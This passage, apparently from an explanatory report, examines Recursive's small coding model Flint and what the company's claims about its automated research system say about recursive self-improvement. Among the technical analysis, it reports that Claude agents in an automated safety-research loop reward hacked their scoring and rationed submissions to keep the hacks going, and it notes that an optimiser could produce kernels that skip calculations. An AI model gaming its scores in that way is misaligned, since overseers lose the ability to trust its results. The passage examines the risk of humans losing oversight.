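# Flint as evidence in the debate over recursive self-improvement

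## What is Flint, and what does recursive self-improvement mean?

Flint is a small language model that writes and edits computer code. The startup Recursive released it for free on 21 October 2026 and said that its automated research system, the Eureka Machine, had helped develop nearly every part of it. Flint runs on a laptop, and far more capable coding models exist. People are interested in Flint mainly for how Recursive made it, because the company's account is relevant to recursive self-improvement. This is the idea that AI systems could take over the work of building better AI systems, with each new system doing that work better than the last.

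### The company and its model

Recursive Superintelligence, known as Recursive, launched publicly on 13 May 2026 with $650 million from investors, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, led the funding round with the investment firm Greycroft. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, runs the company. According to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026), Socher has seven co-founders. They include Yuandong Tian, who directed research at Meta's AI laboratory, and Jeff Clune, a computer scientist known for work on self-improving algorithms. At its launch, Recursive had fewer than 30 employees and no product.

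Recursive's stated aim is a "recursive self-improving superintelligence" that automates the discovery of knowledge. SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) reported that Socher wants to begin with AI research itself and later move on to physics, chemistry and preclinical biology. The founders prefer open-ended algorithms. As described in Der Spiegel (2026), such an algorithm seeks a harder problem after solving one and learns from each, whereas an ordinary algorithm stops once it has solved the problem it was given. Clune compared this to the way scientists let one experiment decide the next. The work requires a lot of computing power, and in July Amazon (2026) announced a $410 million agreement under which Recursive will run its research system on Amazon's cloud for several years.

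Flint was Recursive's first model. *Introducing Flint* gives its size as 40 billion parameters, the numbers (also called weights) that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. Only 2.5 billion of them are active at any moment. Recursive says a small team of people and AI agents built Flint from scratch in under four months. Agents are language models that work through a task in steps and use software tools. Flint is also meant to work as an agent. A user gives it a coding task, and it reads files, runs commands and makes edits. Recursive advises users to break complex jobs into smaller ones and warns that Flint may need more guidance than the larger commercial models.

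Flint has open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters. Constantin (2026) explained in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* that the Apache 2.0 licence allows free use and modification. Open weights do not by themselves include the training data or the records of the research behind a model.

### How developers make a language model

Building a usable model takes a series of stages, here called the model pipeline. A person or a system has to make choices at each stage.

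Developers first decide which text and code the model will learn from, in what proportions, and what to filter out. Software then splits the material into tokens, the units a language model processes and generates. A token is a short word, part of a longer word, or a piece of code such as a bracket.

A network's architecture is its size and internal layout. Flint's is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the parameters for each token. A layer of such a network contains many parallel blocks called experts, and a small component called a router scores them for each token and activates the few with the highest scores. Flint's router chooses six of 256 experts at a time, and one additional shared expert always runs, according to 杨 (2026), *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters,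 and they make up about 6% of Flint's total. The design reduces calculation but not storage, since the router may choose any expert and all of them must be available. Much larger models also use it. inclusionAI's *Ling-3.1-flash*, a general-purpose open model, has 560 billion parameters, fourteen times as many as Flint, and 25 billion active ones, ten times as many.

In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and its parameters come to store most of the model's knowledge. Developers choose a training recipe, which specifies how long to train, how many tokens to process at a time, and which optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters based on the errors in each batch) to use. Pretraining usually uses a large share of the computing budget, so undoing a bad choice takes a lot of computation.

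Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into something useful. Developers choose example tasks and a way to score the model's attempts. For a coding model, the score can simply be whether its program passes the tests.

The finished model may still be too big for the machine it will run on. Quantization shrinks it by storing each parameter with fewer bits. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, 40 billion parameters fill 80 gigabytes, more than the memory of most laptops. At 4 bits they fill about 20. Quantization also makes the model faster, because the chip has to fetch the active parameters from memory for every token it generates, and they take up about 1.25 gigabytes at 4 bits instead of 5 at 16 bits. Rounding the parameters introduces errors, so developers choose which parts of the network to round most and whether to train the model a little more afterwards to recover accuracy.

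The last part is the code that runs the model, a step known as inference. Its core is a set of kernels, low-level programs that each carry out one of the model's calculations on a particular kind of chip. Whoever writes a kernel decides how to divide the arithmetic among the chip's processing units and which numbers to keep in fast memory. With a better kernel, the model gives essentially the same answers faster.

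The stages differ in how long it takes to test a choice. Timing a new kernel takes seconds, while the effect of a different data mixture may show only after a long training run. This matters for automation because software that learns by trial and error needs many trials. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), which presents the first tests of its research system, says the company picked problems with clear metrics and fast feedback.

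### What recursive self-improvement means

The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Conitzer, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, 2026). Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

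A current definition keeps the feedback but does not require an ultraintelligent machine. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a process in which AI helps with its own research and development, producing better AI systems that can then help even more. "Self" here means only that the process feeds back into itself. The definition also does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

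A hypothetical example shows what that condition requires. Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months to produce a model, and an AI assistant cuts this to eight. If the assistant never changes, every later model also takes eight months, so the laboratory has sped up only once and the improvement isn't recursive. Now suppose that each new model makes a better assistant, so that the following models take six months, then five, then four and a half. This is recursive, but the savings halve each time and the schedule levels off at four months. An explosion of Good's kind requires the gains to persist. If every round cut the time by a third, the rounds would take 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months and so on, and in theory an endless succession of models would arrive within three years. In practice, chips, electricity and the length of a training run would limit how short the schedule could get. Whether real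 gains would persist or dwindle is an open question, as The Next Web noted when Recursive launched.

Many systems improve themselves in a weaker sense. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that people designed its learning method, which stayed fixed. AlphaZero got better at chess but not at designing learning methods. In a 2015 classification described in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made the same distinction. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework and has diminishing returns, while the strong form improves the ability to improve.

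### Four ways for AI to take part in building AI

News reports use "AI that builds AI" for several quite different arrangements, and the same headline can fit any of them.

The most common form is engineers using AI as a tool. OpenAI, for instance, splits each request to its models into chunks that many processor cores handle in parallel. The number of chunks used to be fixed. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 then devised a more efficient way to divide the work, which sped up text generation by more than 20%. That gain matters to a company that serves models on a large scale, but it affects only one component of a much larger operation.

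An automated research loop goes further. Software proposes an idea, implements it, tests it and uses the result to choose the next idea, without a person at each step, though people still set the task. A popular small example is AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch. An AI agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on a single chip and checks how well it predicts text. It keeps the change if the score improves, reverts it otherwise, and then tries again. The equal time limit and common measure make the results comparable, and *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* attributes the loop's progress to them.

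Anthropic has run a loop of this type on a safety problem, using a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents that worked in separate sandboxes and shared their findings on a forum. Such a loop can only work as well as its scoring, and the agents found ways of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Limiting how often they could submit solutions did not help, because the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks appeared.

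AI can also do most of the work of making a new model without advancing AI research. Conitzer tried this as an ordinary user could, by asking a commercial AI system to train as large a language model as it could in its current environment. From a single prompt with little detail on how to proceed, the system trained a small model from scratch. When asked to improve the model, it tested a range of changes, apparently with some success. The new model was still far weaker than the system that made it, which Conitzer attributed largely to limited computing power.

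In the remaining arrangement, AI improves the system doing the research. This is the one that fits the definition of recursive self-improvement used here. A project called Bilevel Autoresearch shows the difference by wrapping a second loop around Karpathy's. The inner loop still looks for better ways to train a small model, while the outer loop rewrites the inner loop's search method. Other researchers have built coding agents that edit their own code. In these experiments the agent usually changes its harness (the instructions, tools and control software around a language model), while the model itself stays the same.

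The usual way to improve such agents is to keep the modified versions that do best on programming tests and build further modifications on those. But in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's score on these tests and how promising its later modifications turn out to be, so an agent can be good at programming but poor at producing better agents. Evidence that a research system has made a good product is therefore weak evidence that it has made, or could make, a better research system.

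The degree of human involvement can vary within each of the four arrangements. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 research papers by what the system improves and by who or what checks the improvement: a person who reviews each change, an automatic signal that people audit, or nobody. Nearly all the papers fell into the second group and measured progress against a fixed outside standard. Even specialists disagree about how much human involvement the term "recursive self-improvement" allows. At a meeting of AI safety researchers in October 2026, a working group that included Conitzer asked whether it applies if people still perform some steps, or if they only supply hardware and approve proposals. Conitzer thought that recursive self-improvement already seemed to be happening in the loosest sense, in which AI speeds up a process that people still take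 part in.

### Why a small model drew attention

Flint comes from Recursive, a company that, as The Next Web put it in May, was betting on the self-improvement loop itself as the product. Large laboratories also use AI in their research, but they earn their money by selling access to models. In a talk that Conffab transcribed, Socher described the Eureka Machine as a machine that will eventually make nearly all of humanity's future inventions, a description that recalls Good's last invention. Flint was the first model from this programme that outsiders could download and try.

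Flint's release also came at a tense moment in the debate over self-improving AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had estimated a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to train a more powerful successor without human involvement. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a widely shared post that accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Constantin's article on Flint, published two days after the release, introduced the laptop model alongside the fear that self-improving AI could slip out of human control. Other writers doubt that AI will come up with the ideas that matter. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* predicts that major improvements that need new ideas or fundamental redesign will remain human work for the foreseeable future.

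Both sides have had little public evidence to argue over. The most advanced work happens inside companies, and Chen and colleagues note that outsiders can see only what those companies choose to publish. Recursive published a model and an account of the stages its system had worked on.

Because Flint is a small model, experiments on it are cheap and an automated system can run many of them, but success at this scale may not carry over to models that cost vastly more to train. Still, Conitzer suggests that a few important algorithmic improvements might be enough for an AI system to train a larger and more powerful model than itself. Small models are a natural place to look for such improvements. Recursive calls Flint a starting point on the way to "a research process that improves with each model it produces".

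## What did Recursive claim, and how was it read?

In its launch post of 21 October, Recursive said that the Eureka Machine "helped develop nearly every part of Flint's model-building stack". The company used "stack" to mean the whole model pipeline. It credited Flint itself to a "small team of people and agents" and called the project a practical test of its research system. Over the next few days, journalists and Recursive's chief executive described the AI's role in other terms, some weaker and some much stronger.

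### From "helped" to "largely built"

Some of the mildest descriptions came from outlets mainly interested in Flint as a tool, including the software-operations site DevOps.com (Smith, *Recursive Flint Puts a Fast Agentic Coding Model on Developers' Laptops*, 2026) and the Turkish technology site Webrazzi (*Recursive, yapay zeka desteğiyle geliştirdiği kodlama modeli Flint'i tanıttı*, 2026). TechCrunch and The Next Web gave more prominence to AI's role in developing Flint. The table orders the descriptions from the weakest wording to the strongest.

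| Date | Source | Wording | Attributed to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October | Webrazzi, headline | developed "with AI support" (translated) | No |
| 26 October | Smith, summary | "built with help from" the Eureka Machine | No |
| 21 October | Recursive, launch post | "helped develop nearly every part" of the stack | The company's own words |
| 23 October | Constantin, article text | "helped build nearly every part of it" | Yes |
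| 21 October | TechCrunch, headline | "largely built by AI" | Yes, with "it says" |
| 23 October | Constantin, headline | "largely built by its own AI" | No |

Recursive's phrase "nearly every part" describes how widely the system contributed, but not how much it did in each part. If making a model involves ten jobs of 100 hours each, a system that does 10 hours' work in nine of them has helped with nearly every part and done 9% of the total. If it does 95 hours' work in each of the nine, it has done about 86%. Recursive's sentence would be true in both cases, but "largely built by AI" would be true only in the second. Even then, "built almost entirely by AI" would be an exaggeration, since people did one whole job and some of all the others.

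The headlines also differ from Recursive's account of who built Flint. Recursive wrote that the Eureka Machine's discoveries "helped our small team build Flint from scratch", whereas "largely built by its own AI" makes the system the main builder. In the body of the article, Constantin kept closer to the company's version and repeatedly attributed it to Recursive. A reader who saw only the headline would have taken the company's description of its own work as established fact. Smith and Webrazzi also left out the attribution, but they claimed less than the company did.

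Socher went further than the launch post, reportedly telling Wired that nearly every aspect of Flint was "done and improved upon by AI". His statement omits the word "helped" and comes close to saying that AI built Flint almost entirely. "Improved upon" does allow that AI started from human work, and the launch post describes at least one search that began from a baseline design. The post is as direct as Socher about a few pieces of work. For example, it credits the Eureka Machine with producing the kernels, not just helping people write them. The company therefore claimed that its system produced some components itself and contributed in a less definite way to the rest.

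One Chinese headline may have exaggerated the claim by accident. The DoNews report by 杨 covers Flint's design and test scores but not the Eureka Machine, yet its headline credits "RSI" with training the model from scratch in four months. RSI usually stands for recursive self-improvement, but here it could be short for Recursive Superintelligence, the company that trained the model.

### What the company did not disclose

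When Recursive described how it built Flint, it did not say what percentage of the work the AI did, how many hours people spent, or how much time the system saved them. It also did not say how many people were on the "small team", which parts of the stack the system did not help with, or whether anyone outside the company had audited the division of labour.

The most quotable figure, "under four months", is the time the whole project took. Calculating a speed-up would also require an estimate of how long the same people would have taken without the Eureka Machine. The fairest comparison would probably let them use ordinary AI coding assistants, because otherwise the estimate would credit Recursive's system with gains that any software team can get. The launch post compares one compression method that the system found with the company's earlier baseline, and reports that the new method needed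 nearly half as many training steps. That is a saving in computation, and it doesn't show how much human work the system replaced.

A percentage would have helped only if Recursive had also explained what it was counting. Der Spiegel reported in the summer that AI was writing more than 80% of the code for Anthropic's AI systems, but that the company's developers had to check it line by line. Code written mostly by AI can therefore still require a lot of human labour. The problem is worse for research. If a person spends an afternoon choosing a goal, a system runs a thousand experiments, and the person then picks one of the results to use, the AI has run every experiment but the person has decided what they were for and what to do with them. Counting experiments, lines of code, working hours or decisions would give very different answers about who built the model.

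Outsiders can use the open weights to measure Flint's speed and coding ability, but not to find out who proposed or rejected an idea. Constantin reported that, according to Nvidia, custom code sped Flint up by 55% on Nvidia's RTX Spark machines. Nvidia is an investor in Recursive, so it is not disinterested, and its figure measures the code's performance, not whether people wrote it. To find that out, an auditor would need the logs of the experiments, including the failed ones, and a record of when people stepped in.

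### What people made of it

Much of the coverage treated Flint as a product. Smith emphasised its speed, the privacy of keeping source code on one's own machine and the absence of per-token fees, and thought the launch raised questions for software teams about governing AI agents and checking the quality of their code. Webrazzi likewise told readers they could write software without sending their code to the cloud. These reasons to use Flint would apply equally if people had done all the research behind it.

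Researchers outside Recursive seem to have said little in public about what Flint's origins mean. Interpretations come mainly from the company, journalists, and arguments about self-improving AI that predate the release.

Recursive presented Flint as a first practical test of automated research. Its earlier results were on separate test problems, whereas a working model requires many improvements that fit together. The company argued that the system's contributions built on one another, and gave Flint's speed as the example, since the choice of architecture, the compression and the kernels all contributed to it. This is a fairly modest claim, because a system can pass such a test while people still direct much of the work.

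Flint is also an advertisement for Recursive's commercial bet on self-improving AI. When the company launched in May, it called this the "fastest path to superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Co-founder Tim Rocktäschel borrowed the science fiction writer Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to follow or use. If research is approaching such a barrier, each additional researcher will contribute less, and a laboratory that automates its research could overtake a much larger one.

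If this bet is right, a small team should be able to produce a competitive model in under four months, but a company would also want to show its investors such a result. The bet depends on cost as well as speed, because automated research replaces some salaries with spending on computing power. Recursive's account of Flint's development omits the cost of the experiments, so readers can't tell whether spending the same money on researchers would have achieved less.

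The closest thing to a sceptical reading predates Flint. In the same Der Spiegel article, a researcher named Yang argued that AI-written code let individual developers produce much more but did not yet amount to genuine recursive self-improvement, because people still decided which part of the code the AI should improve and AI was not good enough at judging its own results. Yang warned that a system that can't tell a good result from a bad one might stop after its first loop.

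Yang's first objection still partly applies to Flint. Recursive says the Eureka Machine chooses its own next experiment, but the company set out to make a fast coding model for laptops and had target benchmarks for it. On this view, Flint is a product of automated engineering, and talk of superintelligence exaggerates what it is. The second objection is weaker here because software can time a kernel or run a program's tests without a person to judge the result, so a loop that works on such problems need not stall in the way Yang feared. That objection would matter more for research questions that have no clear score.

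Others may see Flint as an early sign of the danger Constantin raised, that AI could slip out of human control. That fear is more about Recursive's goals than about Flint, a modest model whose weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it. But Flint could be evidence that people are already doing less of the work of building models, which would give them fewer chances to notice a mistake or stop a bad idea. The difference between "helped develop" and "built almost entirely by" therefore matters for safety too. In its account, Recursive does not say how often its staff corrected or overruled the Eureka Machine.

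## Which parts of Flint did the AI work on?

In its launch post, Recursive describes three parts of the Eureka Machine's work in some detail: the search for Flint's architecture, the compression of the trained model, and the kernels that run it on Apple and Nvidia chips. The company chose these three to explain why Flint is fast. It also credits the system with work on the stages in which Flint learned to write code, but doesn't say what that work was.

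### What limits a model's speed on a laptop

A laptop producing a token spends most of its time moving data. For each token, the chip has to fetch every active parameter from memory and do about two arithmetic operations with it. Recursive optimized Flint for two kinds of laptop hardware, one of which is Nvidia's RTX Spark. *Thin, Light and Built for Everything* (Rastogi, 2026) gives the RTX Spark's top speed as one petaflop, or a million billion operations per second, on 4-bit numbers. Flint's 2.5 billion active parameters need about 5 billion operations per token, so the arithmetic alone would allow about 200,000 tokens per second, but Recursive reports just over 150.

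The tighter limit is memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read from memory each second. The model's maximum speed is the bandwidth divided by the amount of data it reads for each token. Recursive measured more than 125 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Pro chip, which has a bandwidth of 273 gigabytes per second, according to Apple.

How much data Flint reads per token depends on how much its developers have compressed it. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 80 gigabytes. Constantin reported Socher as saying that low-bit storage shrank it by 71%. That leaves about 23 gigabytes, or 4.64 bits per parameter. The average is above 4 because compressed formats store extra information. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, each block of 16 parameters shares an 8-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit per parameter. Developers also often keep a few sensitive parts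 of a network at higher precision. If the same average holds for the active parameters, Flint reads about 1.45 gigabytes per token.

| Active parameters | Bits per parameter | Data read per token | Ceiling on an M4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 16 | 6.0 GB | 46 tokens per second |
| 2.5 billion | 16 | 5.0 GB | 55 tokens per second |
| 3 billion | 4.64 | 1.74 GB | 157 tokens per second |
| 2.5 billion | 4.64 | 1.45 GB | 188 tokens per second |

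The reported 125 tokens per second is two-thirds of the ceiling of 188. 杨 gives a more exact figure of 131.22 for an M4 Pro with 48 gigabytes of memory, or 70% of the ceiling. The remaining time goes on arithmetic, delays between calculations, and reading the intermediate results the model keeps for all the preceding text. There are more of these results as a session gets longer, and Recursive's figures of 125 and 150 are for short contexts.

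The same arithmetic helps separate the Eureka Machine's contribution to Flint's speed from that of older ideas. Recursive says Flint runs more than five times as fast as dense models with 25 to 40 billion parameters, which use all their parameters for every token. At Flint's level of compression, a dense model with 25 billion parameters would read 14.5 gigabytes per token and could not exceed 19 tokens per second on an M4 Pro. A mixture of experts with 3 billion active parameters, like the baseline for Recursive's search, has a ceiling eight times as high before any AI system improves it. People who run models on laptops used mixtures of experts and 4-bit storage before Flint. Comparing Flint with other compressed mixtures of experts is a fairer test of the new work, and Recursive claims Flint is up to twice as fast as those.

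### The architecture search

The search began from a baseline with 35 billion total parameters, 3 billion of them active, and ended with 40 billion, 2.5 billion of them active. According to Recursive, the Eureka Machine varied the "expert configurations and widths". The configuration presumably covers how many experts each layer contains and how many of them the router activates. Width is the number of values that a layer, or an expert within it, handles in parallel.

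The total could grow while the active count shrank because adding experts raises only the total, and the number of experts picked for each token affects only the active count. 杨 gives Flint's exact total as 39.8 billion parameters and reports that the router picks six of 256 experts for each token. Let E be the number of parameters in those 256 experts and S the number in everything that runs for every token. Then S + E = 39.8 billion and S + (6/256)E = 2.5 billion, so E is roughly 38.2 billion and S is roughly 1.6 billion. Nearly two-thirds of the active parameters therefore run whichever experts the router picks, and the six chosen experts supply only 0.9 billion. If the router picked eight experts instead, the active count would rise to 2.8 billion and the total would stay the same.

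A larger total parameter count gives the model more room to store knowledge but takes up more memory. At 4.64 bits per parameter, the 5 billion additional parameters add about 3 gigabytes, which is tolerable on the machines Flint is meant for. Local Model Watch's *「Flint-v1.1-GGUF」コーディングエージェント向けMoEモデル* (2026) lists 32 gigabytes of graphics memory as the minimum for Flint 1.1, a later version. A smaller active parameter count reduces the computation for each token, which makes the model faster, by up to 20% in the table above, but may make it less capable.

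The search therefore had to weigh speed against coding ability before Flint existed. Recursive wrote that the chosen architecture "was projected to offer the best combination" of the two among the configurations the system tested. Developers make projections because pretraining every candidate in full would be too expensive. They usually train small versions, or train for a short time, and extrapolate from the results, but Recursive does not describe its own method.

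Speed is much easier to project than coding ability. It depends on the shape of the network and hardly at all on the values of the parameters, so a system can fill an untrained network with random numbers and time it. Coding ability is harder to project because early results can mislead. If design A predicts text slightly better than design B after 1% of the training, B may still overtake A by the end because it learns more slowly at first but keeps improving for longer. A search that ranks designs by their early results would pick the wrong one. Fitting a curve through several measurements reduces this risk but does not remove it. Small, briefly trained models also tend to fail nearly all realistic programming tasks, so the search probably relied on an easier measure, such as how well each candidate predicted code.

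Recursive reports no result for a fully trained version of the baseline, so outsiders can confirm that Flint is fast but cannot tell whether it codes better or worse than the original design would have after the same training. Recursive also does not say how many configurations the system tried. That number would help readers judge how hard the problem was, because a conventional program can also step through combinations of expert counts and widths. Researchers were automating such searches years before language models could act as agents. Agents would add more if they proposed new kinds of layers, but Recursive mentions only configurations and widths.

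Recursive does not name its baseline, which may have been someone else's design. Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has the same total and active parameter counts, as its name indicates.

Recursive is clearer about who set the goal for the architecture than for the other two contributions. "We started by searching for an architecture that would improve throughput on local hardware", it wrote, and it planned to do this by activating fewer parameters per token. "We" most likely refers to Recursive's staff, although the company describes the team as people and agents. Either way, the direction of the search was set before the Eureka Machine compared any configurations. Somebody also had to decide how much coding ability to give up for more speed. If ability had been given more weight, a design with 3 billion active parameters might have been chosen. Recursive does not disclose who decided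 this tradeoff, or whether the system could change it.

### The quantization recipe

After training, the Eureka Machine searched for ways to store Flint's parameters in fewer bits without losing much ability. Recursive says the system reduced the output layer to 4 bits "against common practice". This last layer scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one, and developers often keep it at higher precision because no later layer can compensate for its rounding errors.

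That caution slows a dense model only slightly, but it slows Flint a lot. As an illustration with round numbers, suppose the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and the network represents each with 2,000 numbers, so the output layer has 300 million parameters. The layer fills 0.6 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 0.17 at 4.64 bits. In a dense model with 25 billion parameters, keeping the layer at 16 bits would add about 3% to the 14.5 gigabytes that the chip reads per token. In Flint it would add nearly 30% to the 1.45 gigabytes, and the maximum speed on an M4 Pro would fall from 188 tokens per second to about 145. The effect is larger in Flint because the architecture search had reduced the number of active parameters, which made the output layer a larger share of them.

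This is the most research-like step that Recursive describes, since it goes against a convention for a reason specific to models like Flint. But the reason comes from the company's explanation, which doesn't show whether the system worked it out or a person supplied it afterwards. A program that tried 4 bits in every layer and kept whatever worked would have found the same setting without that reasoning.

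The system then added a training stage to recover the lost accuracy. It used distillation, training the compressed Flint (the student) to imitate the 16-bit original (the teacher). At a given point in a program, the teacher might give one token a probability of 70% and another 20%, while the student, because of rounding errors, gives them 50% and 40%. Training adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student learns more this way than from the correct next token alone, because it also learns how plausible the alternatives were.

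The student trained on its own responses. A compressed model makes slightly different mistakes from the original, and after each mistake it has to continue from text that the original would rarely have produced. Such situations are much more common in the student's own responses than in ordinary training text. The stage was "offline", meaning that the student generated its responses in advance instead of generating new ones after every adjustment. This saves computation, but the responses become less representative as the student changes. The responses came from what Recursive calls a "self-discovered coreset". A coreset is a small set of examples that can stand in for a much larger one. The company does not explain how the system found it.

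Recursive compared this stage with a baseline that used quantization-aware training, an established method that simulates the rounding during training so that the parameters still work once rounded. The new stage needed nearly half as many training steps. How much computation this saved in total is unclear, because generating the responses and running the teacher also take computation, and Recursive does not say whether its comparison includes them. Distillation, coresets and training on a model's own outputs are all established techniques, and the system's contribution was to find a combination that suited this model.

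The finished NVFP4 version scored within 0.7 points of the 16-bit model across the company's benchmarks. On a test with 500 tasks, 0.7 points is three or four tasks. "Across" could mean that the average differed by that much or that no single benchmark differed by more, which would be a stronger result. If the system tried many recipes and kept the one that scored best on these same benchmarks, some of that recipe's apparent quality would be luck, and the loss on new tasks could be larger. Using separate tasks for the search would avoid this, but Recursive does not say whether it did.

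The 0.7-point figure may not apply to every laptop that runs Flint. 杨 reports that Recursive supplies different compressed versions for Nvidia and Apple hardware, and the launch post gives a quality comparison only for NVFP4.

Recursive says this search aimed for a smaller memory footprint with the same capabilities, but doesn't say who set that aim. A system can check size more easily than capability, because software can read a file's size instantly, while measuring capability requires choosing which abilities to test. A recipe can preserve the tested abilities while damaging others.

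### The kernels

The Eureka Machine's last documented job was to speed up the compressed model on particular chips. Recursive says it wrote specialized kernels for low-bit calculations, for the experts, for attention (the operation that lets a model draw on earlier tokens) and for processing the user's prompt. For Apple's M4 and M5 chips, the machine also wrote a "megakernel" in Metal, Apple's programming framework for graphics processors.

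A model normally runs a long series of kernels to generate each token. The processor starts one kernel, waits for the result, writes it to memory and starts the next. Recursive's megakernel combines all these calculations into a single program, so the chip starts one kernel instead of hundreds and can keep more intermediate results in fast memory.

If a network has 40 layers with ten kernels each, and each kernel takes 5 microseconds to start, the starts take 2 milliseconds per token. A dense model with 25 billion parameters needs 53 milliseconds to read its parameters on an M4 Pro, so eliminating the starts would hardly be noticeable. Flint needs only 5.3 milliseconds to read its active parameters, and 2 more would slow it down by over a third. The fewer parameters a model activates, the more there is to gain from removing fixed delays. Recursive says that the system's improvements "build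 on one another", and this is a concrete case. A person or system working only on the kernels, for a different model, might have found little reason to write a megakernel.

The launch post doesn't compare Flint's speed on a Mac with and without the new kernels. For RTX Spark, Nvidia reports a 55% speedup, which Constantin says came without any change to the model. 杨 gives Flint's speed there as 155.82 tokens per second. If Nvidia measured under the same conditions, Flint started at about 100 tokens per second, and the kernels cut the time per token from 10 milliseconds to 6.4. The gain also depends on what software Flint was using before. General-purpose software has to support many models and usually runs each one slower than it could, so an experienced engineer writing kernels for Flint alone would also have achieved part of the 55%. Nobody has published how much such an engineer would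 have gained, or how long the work would have taken.

HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA* (2026), a report on the chipmaker's announcements at a conference in Berlin, gives a higher speed for Flint, 220 tokens per second, but does not name the machine. At 1.45 gigabytes per token, that speed would require about 320 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, more than an M4 Pro has, unless the software produced several tokens each time it read the parameters. The figure therefore does not show any additional gain from the Eureka Machine's work.

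Flint's kernels and smaller number of active parameters could together explain most of its speed advantage over similar models. Compared with a rival that has 3 billion active parameters and runs on general-purpose software, Flint gains up to 20% in speed from having fewer active parameters and perhaps 55% from its kernels. Together, these would make it up to 1.86 times as fast, close to the "up to twice" that Recursive claims. The larger gain comes from the software rather than anything Flint learned, so rivals could narrow the gap with specialized kernels of their own.

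Recursive chose the target chips when it decided to make a model for laptops. The obvious measure of a kernel is how long it takes to run, but a system that optimizes only for time could produce a kernel that skips part of the calculation. The system therefore also needs a test that compares the kernel's results with those of a slower, trusted version. Recursive does not say who wrote such tests for Flint. The company has released rec, a small program for running Flint on recent Macs, so outside programmers can time it and compare its output with that of other software. The quality of the kernels is easier to check than that of the other two contributions, but their authorship is not.

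### What Recursive asserts without detail

The three examples cover only part of the model pipeline. Recursive also credits the Eureka Machine with contributions to data, optimizers, training recipes and infrastructure. Recursive says the system used "the same approach" in these areas, but describes no experiments and gives no results for them.

| Stage | What Recursive says the system did | Who set the goal | Result |
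|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Contributed | Not disclosed | None given |
| Architecture | Searched expert configurations and widths | Recursive ("we") | 40 billion total and 2.5 billion active parameters |
| Optimizers | Contributed | Not disclosed | None given |
| Training recipes | Contributed | Not disclosed | None given |
| Quantization | Chose a 4-bit output layer and added a distillation stage | Goal stated, but not who set it | Training steps nearly halved, scores within 0.7 points |
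| Kernels | Produced kernels for Apple and Nvidia chips | Recursive chose the chips; the rest is not disclosed | 55% faster on RTX Spark, according to Nvidia |
| Infrastructure | Contributed | Not disclosed | None given |

Recursive does not list pretraining and reinforcement learning as separate items. Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to high scores. "Training recipes" could cover both stages or only one.

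"Contributed" is also a broad word. For optimizers, it might mean that the system invented a new rule for adjusting the parameters, or that it tried twenty settings of an existing one. For data, the system could have designed the whole mixture of text and code, or written a script that removes duplicate files. For infrastructure, it might have divided the training among many chips, or restarted it after a failure. Infrastructure, at least, has quick and unambiguous measures like those for the kernels, such as tokens processed per second, so automation there would not be very surprising.

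Data and training recipes are harder to automate, and they matter more to what Flint can do. Changes to the data are slow to test and often have mixed effects. More examples of one programming language might improve the model's work in that language but weaken it in others. Making these decisions well would be better evidence of the Eureka Machine's research ability than producing a fast kernel. Recursive has explained much of Flint's speed but very little of how it learned to program.

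Recursive also doesn't say in the launch post whether other companies' models generated any of the training data. It says it built Flint "from scratch", which usually means that training began with random parameters rather than an existing model. That doesn't rule out synthetic data, which is text or code generated by another model. Developers often have a strong model write programming exercises and solve them step by step, then train a smaller model to imitate the solutions, a form of distillation. The only distillation Recursive describes is from Flint's own 16-bit version.

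If Flint did learn from a stronger model, its coding ability and its scores partly reflect research that another laboratory had already done. The Eureka Machine might still have done useful work by selecting the exercises and discarding bad solutions.

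## What had the Eureka Machine shown before Flint?

Recursive published the first results from its research system on 11 June 2026, about four months before it released Flint. The system had beaten the best public results on three benchmarks, which tested how well it could train a small language model, how quickly it could train one, and how fast it could make kernels run. In a talk on 1 July, Socher called it a first version of the Eureka Machine. Flint took under four months to build, so the company probably started on it soon after these tests. In some ways the tests are better evidence of the system's ability than Flint is, because many people and other AI systems had already worked on the same problems and their scores are public.

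### How the research loop works

The Eureka Machine needs an objective and a way to measure progress towards it. It then repeats a cycle of five steps, which Recursive describes in general terms. If the objective were to shorten an 80-second training run, one cycle might go like this:

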